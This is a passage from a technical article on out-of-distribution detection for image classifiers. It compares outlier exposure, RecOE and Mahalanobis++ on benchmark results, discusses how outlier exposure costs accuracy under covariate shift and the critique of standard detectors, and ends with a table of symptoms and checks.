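RecOE with a frozen network comes closest to a fair comparison because it has the same 68.7% accuracy as the post-hoc rows. Its FPR95 was 1.8 points lower than that of KPCA, and its AUROC was almost the same as that of Mahalanobis++. The 1.8-point difference may be noise. In another version, Shen and colleagues also retrained the classification layer. This doesn't affect RecOE's score, which uses only the features and the subspaces, yet the FPR95 changed from 46.8% to 45.0%. Unless the two runs differed in some other setting, a gap of about two points can arise by chance.

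The full method's advantage also depends heavily on the test images:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 50.2% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 5.7% |
| RecOE | 7.9% | 30.7% | 51.7% | 55.1% |

RecOE did far better than Mahalanobis++ on plants, animals and scenes, but far worse on textures. The better choice therefore depends on whether a developer expects unfamiliar plants or close-ups of fabric or damaged surfaces. Shen and colleagues describe RecOE as particularly good on near-OOD data, with an FPR95 of 41.2% against 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. However, their near-OOD data are two scene collections, SUN and Places, while OpenOOD uses SSB-hard and NINCO, whose images resemble the known classes much more closely.

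RecOE's developers also ran this test themselves, so the evidence would be much stronger if another group re-ran it on SSB-hard and NINCO, with all detectors on matching networks.

### Why outlier exposure weakens at scale

Wang and colleagues found a similar decline with other datasets. On six common test sets for CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6%, with the maximum logit as the score. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested them on new classes from the same field. The easy classes differ clearly from the known ones, and the hard ones resemble them closely. The outliers were either scenes from Places or YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs (AUROC):

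| New classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Training on scenes as outliers helped a little on ImageNet and made results worse everywhere else. Training on outliers from YFCC-15M, which is larger and more varied, gave worse results than training without outliers in every row.

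Wang and colleagues explain this by the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers. They took the features $z_i$ of $n$ test outliers, found the $m$ nearest training outliers $a_{i,j}$ for each, and averaged the distances:

$$d = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert z_i - a_{i,j} \rVert$$

Outlier exposure detected the test outliers less well as this distance grew. A second measure of distance showed the same pattern. For CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours of a test outlier were mostly training outliers, but this was not consistently true for the large datasets. Replacing the usual 300,000 web images with YFCC-15M, which is about fifty times larger, did not improve results on CIFAR-10.

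These are correlations across a small number of datasets, and contamination may have contributed, because a collection of 15 million web photographs almost certainly includes birds, cars and aircraft. A closer outlier pool should help if Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, and a cleaner one should help if contamination is the problem. Training with a filtered version of YFCC-15M would help to decide between the two explanations.

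The distance between the outlier pool and each test set is still useful for checking the test. If a detector does well only on the test sets nearest to its pool, its average score is weak evidence of how it will do on inputs farther away. The developer should compute the features with the classifier from before outlier training, because that training moves the outliers together.

### The cost for familiar objects in new conditions

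*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a drawback that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. The researchers used the OpenOOD code to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with and without outlier exposure, using three seeds. The outliers came from the 597 ImageNet classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift test sets, but not on MNIST's handwritten digits. The researchers attribute this exception to how much digits differ from natural photographs.

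They then measured accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance. Two test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, show CIFAR-10 classes in photographs from other sources. A third, CIFAR-10-C, applies fifteen alterations such as blur, fog and compression to CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under these covariate shifts fell by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the loss, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs.

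The source of the outliers may explain part of the drop. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 consist of ImageNet photographs, as did the training outliers. A network that learned to give uniform predictions on anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph would also do badly on ImageNet photographs of familiar objects. CIFAR-10-C is not drawn from ImageNet, so it is the better test of whether outlier exposure weakens a classifier in general. Repeating the experiment with outliers from another source would show how much of the drop on STL-10 and CINIC-10 remains.

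Wang and colleagues propose a measure called outlier-aware accuracy for systems that should label altered images when they can and reject them when they can't. It counts a decision as correct if the classifier accepts an image and labels it correctly, or if it rejects an altered image that it would have labelled wrongly. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 blurred photographs. It accepts and correctly labels 880 ordinary photographs and 540 blurred ones, and it rejects 300 blurred ones that it would have labelled wrongly. Its outlier-aware accuracy is (880 + 540 + 300) / 2,000 = 86%.

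The result averaged over all thresholds, with the maximum logit as the score, was 0.658 for ordinary training and 0.611 for outlier exposure with YFCC-15M. The same doubts about that pool apply here, but the drop is consistent with the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A classifier for a fixed camera in a factory may never encounter such shifts. But for a phone app or a hospital with several scanners, a 10% loss on familiar inputs could easily outweigh better detection of unfamiliar ones, because they are usually much rarer.

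### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also argues more broadly that no improved score or benchmark can repair the usual detectors. A developer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the MSP and the energy depend on how sure the classifier is about its label, and the Mahalanobis distance depends on how unusual the features are. These detectors can therefore miss inputs from a different distribution and flag inputs from the training distribution.

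A network can extract nearly the same features from an unfamiliar input as from a familiar one. Researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features that separate cats from trucks are nearly the same for dogs as for cats. A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs, such as ImageNet photographs that show several known objects. Scores based on the logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

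Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best that any detector could do with a network's features, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on a difficult test set was more than 5 percentage points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear detector might still reduce it.

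They argue that outlier exposure doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier can still choose only among the known classes, and because the features that distinguish one kind of outlier often don't distinguish another. Adding a class for outliers fails for the second reason. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

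The best reply to the critics is that outlier training changes what the network estimates. The 2022 analysis by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues showed that an ideal binary head or reject class outputs the probability that an input comes from the ID data rather than the outlier pool, which is the kind of quantity the critics say a detector should estimate. Outlier training also encourages the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, which training only to classify airplanes, cats and trucks did not do. The experiment with cups and skyscrapers used only two kinds of outlier, far fewer than the several dozen that worked well in 2018.

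The probability refers to the developer's outliers, so the reply holds only as far as future inputs resemble them, which nothing guarantees. The critics likewise write that the examples for the extra class must represent the inputs the system will receive. Their argument is therefore convincing against any claim that a detector recognises whatever is unfamiliar, but much weaker against a plant app that trains on photographs of flowers because its users are known to submit them.

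### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent results on one or two test sets, ordinary results on the rest | Those sets share a source or format with the pool | Compare the distances from the pool to each test set, and repeat with another pool |
| Better far-OOD detection, no change on near-OOD data | The pool contains nothing close to the known classes | Add near misses and test on similar classes from another source |
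| The outlier loss falls quickly, but test results don't improve | The network has learned an easy cue, such as blur or compression | Give held-out ID images the same blur or compression and see whether confidence collapses |
| Accuracy or confidence falls for a few classes | Familiar objects in the pool, or outliers very close to those classes | Use the earlier classifier to find pool images it assigns to those classes, and inspect them |
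| Accuracy falls for most classes | $\lambda$ or the learning rate is too high | Lower each in turn and compare with the copy that trained without outliers |
| Accuracy holds on the original test images but falls on photographs from elsewhere | The network treats the source of the outliers as a sign of unfamiliarity | Test known classes from a third source, then change the source of the pool |
| Every detector has a high FPR95 on the same test set | Familiar objects in the test set | Inspect the test images that any detector accepts with high scores |
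| Outlier training beats the MSP but not Mahalanobis++ | The MSP was too weak a baseline | Run Mahalanobis++ on the outlier-trained network as well |
| The best method changes from run to run | Too few seeds or test images | Compute the standard error of the difference and add runs |
| The detector accepts noise or blank frames | The pool contains only photographs | Test these inputs separately and filter them with a simple rule |
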